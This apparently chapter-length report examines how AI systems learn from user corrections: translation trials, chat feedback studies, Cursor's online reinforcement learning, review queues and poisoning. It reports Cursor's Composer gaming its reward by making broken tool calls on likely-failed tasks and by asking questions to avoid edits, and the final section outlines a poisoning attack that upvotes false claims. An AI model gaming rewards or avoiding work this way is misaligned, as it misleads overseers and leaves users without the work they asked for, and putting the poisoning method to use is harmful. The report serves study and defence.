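The simulation greatly overstated the amount of editing, as expected with reference translations, but it predicted the benefit of adaptation better. With only three translators, the second document seemed to benefit far more than in the simulation, but with six, the reduction in editing shrank to 1.9 points, close to the simulated 1.1. Measured by BLEU, the benefit was still larger with people than in the simulation, especially on the second document.

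The simulation also included a longer, 1,500-sentence document, on which adaptation reduced the editing needed by 10.4 points. If that result holds for people, these short trials may understate the benefits for a large manual.

### Forgotten terms and invented words

The translators in the first three-person trial did not know which system they were using, but afterwards all three identified the adaptive one, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight. They noticed that corrections to product names and grammar carried over to later sentences, so their remaining edits were mostly to style. They also noticed that the system sometimes "forgot" a technical term and translated it wrongly, but Domingo and colleagues did not count how often this happened.

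Domingo and colleagues counted made-up words. The static system produced 3 in the first document and 8 in the second. The adapted systems produced 4 or 5 in the first and between 6 and 17 in the second, depending on the translator. In five of the six cases, the adapted system produced more than the static system did for the same text.

Some of the words the adapted systems invented were almost right, such as *válvulos*, which has the wrong gender, for *válvulas* ("valves"). Domingo and colleagues think these are harder to spot than obvious nonsense, but they didn't test this.

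### A recent trial with a language model

The adaptive systems in these trials used phrase tables or small neural networks. *CHORUS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is instead based on GPT-5.3, and was tested with 30 licensed English–Chinese translators. It gives the translator separate suggestions on accuracy, terminology, style and four other aspects of the text. It learns in context, by adding the five edits that took the most effort to later prompts as examples. It estimates the effort from pauses, keystrokes and other signs.

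The effort an edit takes doesn't always reflect how much it matters. Changing "housing" to "casing" takes a moment but matters to the client, while a translator might spend a minute rewriting a sentence into one that is equally good. Wang and colleagues did not test whether weighting edits by effort works better than using the latest edits.

Translators finished 33.8% faster with CHORUS than with GPT-5.3 in an ordinary chat window, and their final texts scored 3.1 BLEU points higher against independent reference translations. The time saving was much larger and clearer than in the older trials, but the comparison was different. CHORUS has its own editing interface, while people using the chat window had to write their own prompts. The researchers also cleared the chat history between sentences, so an instruction such as "always say casing" would have been lost after each one.

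The advantage grew as people worked, which could have been because CHORUS learned their preferences or because they got better at using it. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the whole workflow and leave tests of its parts to future work. The obvious next test would be to have translators use the same interface with its memory on for some texts and off for others.

Without such a test, most of the evidence on adaptation itself comes from systems that are six or more years old. With those systems, translators in the Heidelberg and medical trials had to change well over a third of the text, whereas *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* reports an average HTER of 8% for translators in 2026. The HTER for experts in language technology was more than 10 points higher, a bigger difference than adaptation made in any of the older trials that reported it in points. The texts and languages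 differ, but if drafts now need so little correction, an adaptive system has fewer obvious errors to remove, and a larger share of what it learns may be the editor's habits.

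## What logs of deployed assistants show about user feedback

While researchers running a trial can ask translators to correct every sentence, users of a deployed system correct only what they choose to, usually with a click or a short complaint. An early attempt to train a translation system on this kind of feedback shows that a click can carry very little information.

### Star ratings at eBay

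eBay translated English product titles into Spanish and let shoppers rate each translation from one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used about 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05), although the experts barely agreed with one another either. eBay had not told shoppers what the stars meant, so some may have been rating the photo, the product or the whole purchase. One title, a list of bean varieties, averaged 1.0 from shoppers and 4.66 from the experts. The shoppers' low rating may have been justified, because the translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from the variety Purple King to the end of another name.

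Training on the ratings did not improve the system. It scored 28.4 BLEU before training and between 28.2 and 28.4 afterwards, and randomly shuffled ratings gave the same result as real ones. Kreutzer and colleagues then used only the five-star translations, treating them as model answers, and BLEU rose to 34.4. A random selection of the same size reached 34.2, and the whole log reached 34.5. The gain therefore came from learning what eBay titles look like, and selecting translations by rating made no measurable difference.

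Shoppers' searches and clicks provided a better signal than explicit ratings. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the log kept both the query and the title. For example, a shopper might search for *candado bicicleta* ("bicycle lock") and click on a title that used *cerradura*, another word for a lock. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the system for using words from the query, so it would learn to prefer *candado*. On its own, that reward would have taught the system to write titles containing only query words, so they combined it with ordinary training on the logged translations.

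With the combination, 68% of query words appeared in the titles, compared with 63% for training on the same log without the reward. BLEU hardly differed (34.5 and 34.4), although the titles needed slightly less editing to match the reference. The clicks therefore helped mainly with the vocabulary they directly recorded.

### Five kinds of feedback in a chat

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort chat users' reactions into five classes. If an assistant had translated the pump sentence with "separate the pump from the net", the user might respond with:

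- *praise*: "Great, thanks."
- *rephrasing*: "Translate this sentence for a maintenance manual."
- *an objection without a correction*: "That's wrong."
- *an objection with a correction*: "That's wrong, *Netz* means the mains here."
- *a request for clarification*: "What net is this about?"

The fourth is the most useful for training because it includes the fix. The last is ambiguous, since people also ask follow-up questions about answers that were broadly right.

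Three research groups have counted feedback in WildChat, a set of about a million conversations from people who shared their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT's models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 of these conversations by hand, along with 74 from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, and Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WildFeedback*, used language models to label feedback on a larger scale.

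| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, WildChat | Second user messages with any of the five classes | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Liu and colleagues, LMSYS | Second user messages with any of the five classes | 43 of 74 (58%) |
| Jin and colleagues, WildChat | All user messages that retry a request and add feedback | 26.5% |
| Jin and colleagues, WildChat | All user messages that repeat a request and add nothing | 4.8% |
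| Jin and colleagues, WildChat | All user messages that express praise or satisfaction | 1.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, WildChat | Multi-turn conversations with clear satisfaction or dissatisfaction | 12.8% |

Much of the variation comes from the definitions. Liu and colleagues count a substantial rewrite of a request as feedback, while Jin and colleagues count it as a new request. The labelling is also unreliable. The model that Liu and colleagues used for their larger samples matched a person's label for only 49% of messages in complete conversations. The same logs can therefore reasonably be described as showing that feedback is common or that it is rare.

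Shi and colleagues also found far more complaints than praise, with 27,711 messages expressing dissatisfaction and 8,186 expressing satisfaction. Most of the dissatisfied users wanted a revision or had noticed a factual error.

Learning from praise is also risky. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users, particularly in LMSYS, were praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. A developer who trained the model to produce more of what users praised would reinforce those answers too.

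### Does the feedback improve the answers?

Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints and tested whether their content was useful. They took requests where the user had complained about the answer and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, answer each one twice, once from the request alone and once from the request, the original answer and the complaint.

A reward model, a program trained to score answers, compared answers informed by a user's complaint with answers that were not. On the LMSYS requests, it scored the informed answer higher 48% of the time when its input included the complaint and only 19% of the time when it didn't, so by this measure the complaints did not help.

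Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the models' responses. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat requests (higher is better).

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
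|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with complaints, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions but clearly hurt performance on the long ones. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than it had before training. Training on LMSYS requests gave similar results, except that the complaints made no difference to Mistral's MT-Bench score. Most of Mistral's large gains came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no user feedback.

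Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe may say afterwards that it should be vegan. Training a model to answer the first message with a vegan recipe teaches it to guess what the user hasn't said. This resembles the case of the clinicians' notes, where models learned to add facts that were missing from their input.

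The pasta example comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, which disputes the idea that feedback is too noisy to be useful. They first removed complaints that would not apply to everyone asking the same question. Only 48% of what their program had identified as feedback passed this filter. The rest was unsuitable for a shared update, though it might have been fine for a personal one.

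The main experiment uses errors whose correct fix is known. It starts with 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics, and answers to them from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model then planted one error in each answer in four different ways. It might swap cause and effect, leave out a crucial detail, replace a name or number, or reverse a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete all accounts.

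Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the damaged answers. On a subset, Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much the simulated user told the models. The table shows the share of errors the models fixed.

| What the simulated user said | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 49% |
| The answer is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong with it | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

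Even a bare "that's wrong" helped, and an objection with a correction helped most. The weaker model gained far more, which suggests that such feedback will help less as models get better at finding their own mistakes.

On 1,000 real complaints, feedback raised the share of issues Gemini resolved from 70% to 89%, and the share Qwen resolved from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable because a model did the checking, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The test is also somewhat circular, because it measures whether the revision addressed the complaint, which only one of the two revisers had seen.

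Don-Yehiya and colleagues next had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between revisions made with and without feedback. For Gemini Flash's revisions of the planted errors, the judge chose the version made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. When only the version made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it in 55% of cases, compared with only 34% of the comparable cases with real complaints.

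When the judge compared each damaged answer with its original, which differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 97% of the time. But it missed the same kind of error when the two texts differed in many other ways. Revisers without feedback made more changes to style, and the judge seems to have favored those changes. Judges also did worse on errors they could not fix without feedback. Gemini Flash chose the correct revision 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the error unaided, and 72% when it had needed feedback.

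This is a good reason to distrust Liu and colleagues' first comparison, in which a reward model rejected the informed answers. It counts less against their training results, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models. They showed that accurate feedback helps a model correct the answer the feedback is about. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on such corrections improves a model's answers to other people's questions, and feedback could help with the first task without helping with the second. GPT-4 scored the training results and may well have missed real improvements on the harder benchmark. But the scores it gave on MT-Bench did improve, and poor judging alone is unlikely to explain Mistral's 20-point drop.

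### Training on mined conversations

A fairer test would train a model on repaired answers and then give it problems with checkable solutions. Jin and colleagues came close to this in mathematics, using 10,000 incorrect solutions in which people had already marked the faulty steps. They simulated a user who said, for example, that step 3 seemed to have an error. The model rewrote its solution, and they trained it to prefer the rewrite. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. So training on feedback can improve performance on tests whose scores a model judge can't inflate, at least when the feedback is always accurate, as it was here.

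Jin and colleagues used ordinary conversations from WildChat to train Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. In the first, the model rewrites an answer after a user complains and is then trained with DPO to prefer the rewrite. The researchers discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original answer. Some filtering proved essential, but if Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, this filter will also remove some genuine fixes.

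The second way, which doesn't need complaints, starts with a language model summarising each user's past conversations into a description of their tastes. The system then writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the description picks the best and worst for training. After an adjustment for answer length, the trained model won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares its answers to 805 questions with a fixed competitor's. This was the best result of any method tested, but it reflects how well the reward model's preferences match the judge's as much as what the system learned from users.

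Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, so they kept the users' messages and replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. The users' complaints in the training data were therefore about answers that the data no longer contained.

WildFeedback (Shi and colleagues) also turns complaints into preference pairs. GPT-4 summarises what the user seems to have wanted, then uses that summary and a reminder to be safe to write a better answer. The original answer becomes the rejected one. Training Microsoft's small Phi 3 model on about 20,000 such pairs raised its AlpacaEval score from 24.3% to 34.9%.

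In the control, Phi 3 reached 32.5% after training on a similar number of GPT-4 answers to requests from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset with no user feedback. That is a gain of 8.2 points, compared with 10.6 for WildFeedback. WildFeedback did better in five of six such comparisons on this benchmark, so it may have a real advantage, but that could come from its more realistic requests rather than from the complaints.

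Shi and colleagues also tested the models on requests from people whose chats they had not used for training. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. When the GPT-4 judge received a checklist of what the user wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8%. This fits Don-Yehiya and colleagues' view that a judge needs help to recognise an answer that satisfies the user, although the training answers were also based on summaries of what users wanted. The test also favours common tastes, because Shi and colleagues chose requests from users whose preferences resembled many others.

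In *IEvoAgent*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) use feedback both before and after release. They found that the type of answer an assistant gives helps predict how users react, and they used these patterns to build a table that estimates the reward for each type. Before release, they train the model on individual answers marked as good or bad. After release, the system updates the table as users react and revises its own prompt to match, so it can adapt without changing its weights. They report improvements over open-source baselines on WildBench and two multi-turn conversation benchmarks.

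### Retraining a coding tool several times a day

All of these experiments used old logs, which show how a user reacted to one answer but not how the same user would have reacted to another. Feng (2026) points out in *Learning on the job* that a customer conversation, unlike a simulated task, cannot be restarted from the same state. Cursor, which makes a code editor, deals with this by releasing new versions quickly and watching what users do next. The figures below come from Cursor, which published no sample sizes or margins of error with them.

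Cursor's Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained in September 2025 how the company trains on these choices. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

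0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. The training method needs users' reactions to the current model, not an earlier one, so Cursor releases each update before calculating the next. At the time, one cycle took an hour and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to ignore.

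In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing for unexpected losses of ability. In a comparison run on live users, edits by the retrained model were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These gains are small, and an edit that stays in the code, like an unedited draft, may be one that nobody checked.

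Composer also learned two ways to score well without helping. One involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read files or run programs. Cursor's training pipeline originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer could avoid the penalty for a failed task by making a broken call. It began to do this on tasks it was likely to fail, and Cursor fixed the problem by counting those examples as failures. Feng describes a similar problem in another training run, which discarded any attempt that ran out of time. On hard problems, a model could avoid a score of zero by making many slow tool calls until the time limit expired.

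In the second case, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits, since the reward penalised bad code but not declining to write code. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Tab's simplified reward shows how this can happen: an edit with a 10% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.15, so making no edit is better. That incentive is sensible for an autocomplete tool, but it rewards an assistant asked to fix a bug more for avoiding the work than for attempting it.

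Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks more readily than simulated tasks do, because people trying to get work done will object. That is only true of problems that users notice and the company measures. Cursor found the drop in editing because it was tracking how often the model edited. Users may never object to a wrong answer that pleases them, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed.

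### Who stays silent

All of these methods learn from the people who reacted. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chat assistant gets something wrong. Many repeat or slightly reword the request because that takes the least effort. If that fails, they start a new chat, try a different assistant or fix the answer themselves. One participant gives up if a task isn't working within 15 to 20 minutes.

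Some users want to explain the problem but can't find the words, or are learning the subject from the assistant and don't feel able to correct it. Others never check the answer closely enough to find a mistake. The five inexperienced users tended to abandon the task, and some had not realised they could tell the assistant what was wrong.

When a user gives up on a poor reply or fixes it by hand, the log usually shows only an ordinary conversation that ended. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) try treating a user's departure as a sign that the last reply was poor, though they call such signals coarse proxies. People also leave when they have what they came for. The most valuable correction, the edited version that the user sent to a client, usually doesn't reach the log.

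Users who give feedback may not represent those who don't. Jin and colleagues estimate that 50% of WildChat users prefer expansive answers and 36% prefer concise ones. Suppose that 1,000 users with those preferences all receive answers of medium length. Those who want more will often ask for it because they still need the information, while those who want less can skim. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second ask for a change (both rates are invented), the log contains 150 requests for longer answers and 18 for shorter ones. Requests for longer answers then make up 89% of the total, although only 58% of the users in these two groups prefer longer answers. Training a shared model on this log would make answers longer for everyone, including the 360 users who wanted them shorter.

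Collecting more data would not help, because the same people would stay silent. The developer could give each complaint from the quieter group more weight, but would first have to find out how often that group speaks up. It could do this by asking a random sample of users, including those who said nothing, what they thought.

Feedback data also overrepresents persistent users. In Liu and colleagues' hand-labelled WildChat conversations, 85 of the 165 pieces of feedback came from the fifth message or later. One person who argues with an assistant for an hour can supply more training examples than dozens of people who gave up after the first answer. Developers can limit this imbalance by capping the number of examples from each conversation.

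People can give more detailed feedback when the interface helps them write it. Sharma and colleagues had 20 people complete one writing task with ChatGPT and another with a version that let them comment on specific passages, compare answers and get help wording their feedback. With the second version, the share of feedback messages specific enough to act on rose from 66% to 91%, and the average message length rose from 242 to 585 characters. The participants did not rate themselves as more productive or the finished text as better, and nine of them felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. They were also volunteers in an hour-long study, and in everyday use the people willing to do the extra work may be those who already give feedback.

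## Who approves a correction, and what waiting for approval costs

A developer who can't trust every edit can have someone check corrections before they affect other users. Translation companies already do something like this because they have to deliver a correct text. According to do Carmo and Moorkens, it is fairly common for a second translator to revise the whole text after the first has corrected the machine's draft and before the client receives it. This may be the first time anyone rereads the corrected text, since post-editors are under pressure not to revise their own work.

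The client may then want changes too. In the pump manual, the reviser might leave the sentence alone, but the client might ask for "isolate" instead of "disconnect". The agency stores the approved text in a shared translation memory, which an engineer may use months later to train a model. A correction can get lost at any of these steps. For example, if the client changes "disconnect" only in the delivered document, the memory will keep the old wording.

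Translators often can't tell what happened to their corrections. Nunes Vieira and Alonso (2018) interviewed 30 translators, managers and technology specialists in 11 countries, and many complained of having to correct the same machine errors repeatedly. Nunes Vieira and Alonso expected adaptive systems to end this problem permanently, but Moslem was still hearing about it six years later. One freelancer said that translation companies provide "the least information possible" and contact translators only when they dislike the work. One company did give new post-editors a video lecture about their mistakes, but it didn't cover what the system had learned from their corrections.

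At a public discussion of the interviews in Bristol, someone asked whether agencies train their systems on freelancers' translations and whether they ask permission. Participants considered a fee for translators whose work improves a client's system, but thought it would be hard to arrange because it is often unclear who owns the data. Nunes Vieira and Alonso give no figures for how long corrections wait or how many end up in a training set.

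### Microsoft's website corrections

Microsoft's Collaborative Translations Framework let visitors to a website correct its machine translation. According to *The Impact of Crowdsourcing Post-editing with the Collaborative Translation Framework* (Aikawa, Yamamoto and Isahara, 2012), the site's owner could appoint moderators and translators, whose corrections replaced the machine's text. An anonymous visitor's correction appeared only as an alternative, which other visitors could edit, vote for or report.

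Microsoft's *Collaborative Translation Framework (CTF)* explains that the site's administrators decided whether an alternative should replace the published text. They could also add approved corrections to the training data for their own translation system. Microsoft highlighted sentences with pending suggestions on the page so that administrators could find them. Microsoft's descriptions don't include approval rates or waiting times.

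In a trial in late 2011, Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan hired foreign students to correct machine translations of its English website into nine languages. The students all had the translator role, so their edits could replace the machine's text without a moderator's approval. The counts that Aikawa and colleagues give for each language add up to 11,977 edits to 7,962 sentences, or about one edit every three minutes of the students' assigned time. At two minutes per edit, a reviewer would have needed about 400 hours, or roughly 60% of the time assigned to the students.

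In *How Good Is Crowd Post-Editing?*, Tatsumi, Aikawa and colleagues (2012) asked professional translators to judge translations of 567 sentences that students had edited in all four of the most heavily edited languages. The professionals saw every version of a sentence in random order and chose the one that best conveyed the meaning, or wrote their own if none was acceptable.

| Professionals' choice | Chinese | Indonesian | Spanish | Vietnamese |
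|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest edit | 68% | 64% | 46% | 59% |
| An earlier edit | 15% | 6% | 27% | 12% |
| The uncorrected machine translation | 10% | 7% | 9% | 4% |
| None of them | 7% | 22% | 18% | 25% |

A moderator who made the same choices as the professionals would have replaced the latest edit with another existing version for 13% to 36% of the sentences. Some of those replacements would have been matters of preference, because the professionals picked only the best version and others may have been acceptable. For up to a quarter of the sentences, the moderator would have had to write a new translation, which takes longer than approving or rejecting one. More editing did not reliably improve the translations. When students had edited a sentence three times, the professionals chose an earlier edit slightly more often than the last one, except in Vietnamese.

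Microsoft (2017) announced that it would close the scheme on 31 January 2018, and directed customers to a tool for training their own translation systems. One reason it gave was convenience, since customers could update translations in batches instead of phrase by phrase. They could also choose whether Microsoft could use their corrections to improve its general service. Okapi Framework's *Microsoft MT*, a notice by developers whose software used the scheme, says that Microsoft was disabling the functions for adding translations in order to comply with an EU privacy regulation. Corrections that users had already submitted would continue to appear.

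### Google's volunteers

Google relied on volunteers to check each other's work. Its Translate Community opened in 2014, and Google Translate users could also click a button to suggest a better translation. Under the instructions in Google's *Check translations*, volunteers mark each translation as correct or incorrect, or flag it as inappropriate.

Niu (2015) reported in *Translate Community* that more than a million people had made 50 million contributions over the previous year, and that almost half of the phrases people most often typed into Google Translate had translations from the community. By the service's tenth anniversary in 2016, Google counted 90 million contributions. Niu gives no approval rate or waiting time, and the share of common phrases with community translations doesn't show how many of the 50 million contributions Google used.

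Google has a practical reason to want volunteers to do the checking. At two minutes each, 50 million contributions would take about 1.7 million hours to review, a year's work for roughly 1,000 full-time staff.

In March 2024, Google (2024) said it had turned off the Contribute feature. It explained that volunteers had often helped when the system made mistakes, but that the system had since improved enough not to need them. The notice gives no figures to show whether the suggestions had become less useful or took too much work to check. Users can still rate a translation "good" or "poor" and select a reason, as Slator's *Google Translate Shuts Down Contribute* reports, but can no longer use the feature to supply the right wording.

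### Wikipedia's reviewed edits

Wikipedia provides the best public evidence on what happens when changes have to wait for approval, although its edits are not corrections to a machine's output. In 2008, German Wikipedia introduced Flagged Revisions, which hides edits by new or unregistered users from most readers until a reviewer approves them. Experienced users' edits normally appear at once. Registered users gain this privilege automatically after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments. After a year's trial, the community voted 905 to 362 to keep the system.

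*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) found that edits by people without accounts waited a median of two hours for review on German Wikipedia, which had 19,994 reviewers. On Russian Wikipedia, which had 2,422 reviewers, the median was more than 13 days. *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024) collected figures from 11 language editions, including Ukrainian Wikipedia, where the median wait was 27 days and one wait in 20 was longer than about 170 days.

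In their 2022 analysis, Tran and colleagues compared activity on 17 Wikipedias in the year before and the year after each introduced the system. For people without accounts, the number of publicly visible edits that other users later reversed fell by about 1.8 standard deviations. New users became only slightly less likely to return, although there was some evidence that people without accounts edited less. The first result shows that the system hid edits that someone recognised as bad, but not how many errors reviewers approved, because a false statement that nobody removed would not be counted. Tran and colleagues also did not report what share of the waiting edits reviewers approved.

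Despite these results, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stopped new installations in 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time needed to configure and maintain the software. Some people there also believed the system was harmful, but an employee who looked for evidence for this found only "a feeling it's bad". English Wikipedia had already limited its version to certain frequently vandalised articles because its editors judged that they could not review changes to every article.

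### How a queue grows

Suppose users of a translation system submit 1,000 corrections a day, and each takes two minutes to review. Three reviewers working 7.5 hours a day can clear 675, so the queue grows by 325 a day. After 30 days, 9,750 corrections are waiting. If the reviewers take them in order, a correction submitted that day will wait about two weeks.

Five reviewers from the start could clear 1,125 corrections a day, so no lasting queue would form. If the company hires the two extra reviewers only after 30 days, the queue shrinks by 125 a day and takes 78 days to clear.

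Delay also creates more work. If the system writes "net" for "mains" three times a day across all its users, a two-week wait leads to about 40 more wrong sentences. Users will correct some of them, and those corrections will join the queue too. Grouping identical corrections would let a reviewer decide on them once, at least where the context is the same.

### Ways to avoid reviewing everything

The following example compares the alternatives using invented rates, and its results are averages. Of 1,000 corrections, 900 are good and 100 are bad. Every reviewer approves 90% of the good corrections they check and 20% of the bad ones. A quality-estimation program marks 300 corrections as doubtful, including 70 of the bad ones.

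| Method | Good corrections shared | Bad corrections shared | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 900 | 100 | None |
| Each correction affects only its author | 0 | 0 | None |
| A reviewer checks everything | 810 | 20 | 33 hours |
| Two other users must approve | 729 | 4 | None |
| A reviewer checks the 300 doubtful ones | 877 | 44 | 10 hours |
| A reviewer checks a random 5% | 896 | 96 | 1.7 hours |

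*Immediate effect for the corrector only* removes the wait for the person who cares most about the correction. The translator of the pump manual sees "casing" on the next page, whatever a reviewer decides later. Bad corrections still affect their author's own work, and other users don't benefit from a correction until someone approves it for sharing. This method works well with any of the others.

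*Agreement between users* blocks the most bad corrections in the example, but only because the two users' decisions are independent. If both users are likely to make the same mistake, or are one person with two accounts, the number of bad corrections shared could rise from 4 towards 20. The method also rejects the most good corrections, and corrections to rare terms may wait indefinitely for a second opinion. Having users vote on a proposed correction is better than waiting for two people to submit identical wording, because translators often fix the same error differently.

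Automatic quality estimates save staff time by letting apparently safe cases through without review. The company ModelFront uses them this way for translations. In Slator's *Does Word-Level Quality Estimation Really Improve AI Translation Post-Editing*, its chief executive said that customers automatically verify as many segments as they safely can, and people edit the rest. The article gives no error rate for the segments that people skip. The executive also described the human edits as key to monitoring and training the system. But if those edits come only from doubtful segments, the developer won't learn about mistakes in the segments the program rates as safe, so people should check some of those too.

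Estimates don't necessarily make the remaining checks faster. In the trial by Sarti and colleagues, the highlights helped with serious errors, but they did not consistently speed up translators' work, and many translators found them distracting. A simple signal such as sentence length may also help select doubtful cases. In the Toyohashi trial, the Spanish sentences that professionals had to retranslate averaged 19.2 words in the English original, compared with 13.6 for those where the latest edit was best. The difference was similar for Indonesian and Vietnamese but not statistically significant for Chinese.

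*Random audits* are cheap and good at revealing a widespread problem. If each correction has a 5% chance of being checked, all 100 bad ones escape with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The audit therefore includes at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

On average, though, the audit sample includes only five of the 100 bad corrections, and the other 95 still affect the system. The fallible reviewer in the table has a 98.3% chance of catching at least one and removes four on average. An audit is also much less likely to detect a small problem. With only 10 bad corrections, even a perfect reviewer has just a 40% chance of seeing at least one, which is a serious limitation because a hostile user may need only a few.

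Removing a bad correction therefore matters less than what the developer does next. If all 100 bad corrections came from the same account, finding one could lead a reviewer to the rest. If they came from many people, the audit mainly provides a rough estimate of the error rate. Five bad corrections in a sample of 50 suggest a rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 22%. The developer may then have to hold back the whole batch for review.

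*Staged release with rollback* tests the combined effect of many corrections. The developer trains a new version, gives it to a small group of users and withdraws it if the results get worse. This can reveal harm that no reviewer would notice in a single correction, such as "mains" appearing in fishing brochures. It can also miss rare errors: if the new version makes a mistake once in every 10,000 sentences, a test group that translates 20,000 has a 14% chance of never seeing it. Even a frequent fault can go undetected if the tests don't measure it, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. When batches are smaller, a rollback discards fewer good corrections along with the bad ones.

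### The case against approval gates

Requiring approval can keep a system out of date. On Wikipedia, a pending edit also holds back later edits to the same article, even those by trusted users, so the version readers see may grow older and older. Some smaller Wikipedias couldn't keep up with reviews and asked to show the newest version by default, which meant giving up most of the protection that review provided. A correction system can avoid this problem by storing corrections separately, so that a dispute over "casing" doesn't delay a correction to "mains". It still needs enough reviewers, or a rule that limits which corrections they have to review.

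Reviewers may also approve corrections without checking them properly. To keep up with 1,000 corrections a day, the three reviewers in the example would have to cut their time on each from 120 seconds to 81. According to Tran and colleagues, Wikipedia's editors could not agree on what approval meant. Some thought reviewers should only stop obvious vandalism, while others expected them to check facts. One asked whether a reviewer had to confirm that a cited offline book existed.

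A developer can reduce this problem by telling reviewers exactly what to check, and can measure what remains by adding known bad corrections to the queue. If reviewers approve 20 of 100 planted errors, they are missing roughly a fifth of errors of that kind. Unreliable review may still be worth having, but other people should not treat approval as proof that a correction is right.

The remaining objection is that requiring approval can impose one reviewer's taste on everyone. Some English Wikipedia editors feared that reviewers would use their position to force through the content they preferred. The risk is greater in translation, where professionals differ widely in how much they edit and many of their edits are optional. For example, a reviewer who dislikes the word "casing" could keep it out of every client's manuals.

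Without an approval step, the taste of the most recent or most persistent editor may prevail instead. A better remedy is to limit what reviewers can decide. They could keep a correction out of the shared model only by identifying an error or explaining why it doesn't apply generally, and the translator could keep using it in the meantime. The choice between "housing" and "casing" would then stay with the client.

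## Poisoning experiments: what a hostile user can teach a system

*Poisoning* means supplying corrections or ratings meant to make the trained system behave wrongly. An honest user who makes a bad correction usually makes it only once, and other people's corrections may outweigh it, but a hostile user can make the same bad correction hundreds of times on a point that nobody else has corrected.

The attacker here has an ordinary account. They choose their own prompts and ratings but can't access the model's weights, the training program or anyone else's data. The provider trains one shared model on everyone's feedback. With a chat assistant, the model writes the answers that the attacker rates.

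*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested two assumptions that gave developers reason to think such ratings carry little risk. The first is that other users' ratings should drown out one person's. The second, which matches how researchers often described preference learning, is that it changes a model's tone and style but not its knowledge.

### Teaching a false claim with ratings

In one attack, a user gets the model to produce a false statement some of the time and gives it a thumbs up when it appears. Training on this feedback then makes the model more likely to repeat the statement, even in reply to ordinary questions.

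The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It trained on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were hostile and the rest came from a standard feedback dataset. The training method was KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer instead of from comparisons between pairs of answers.

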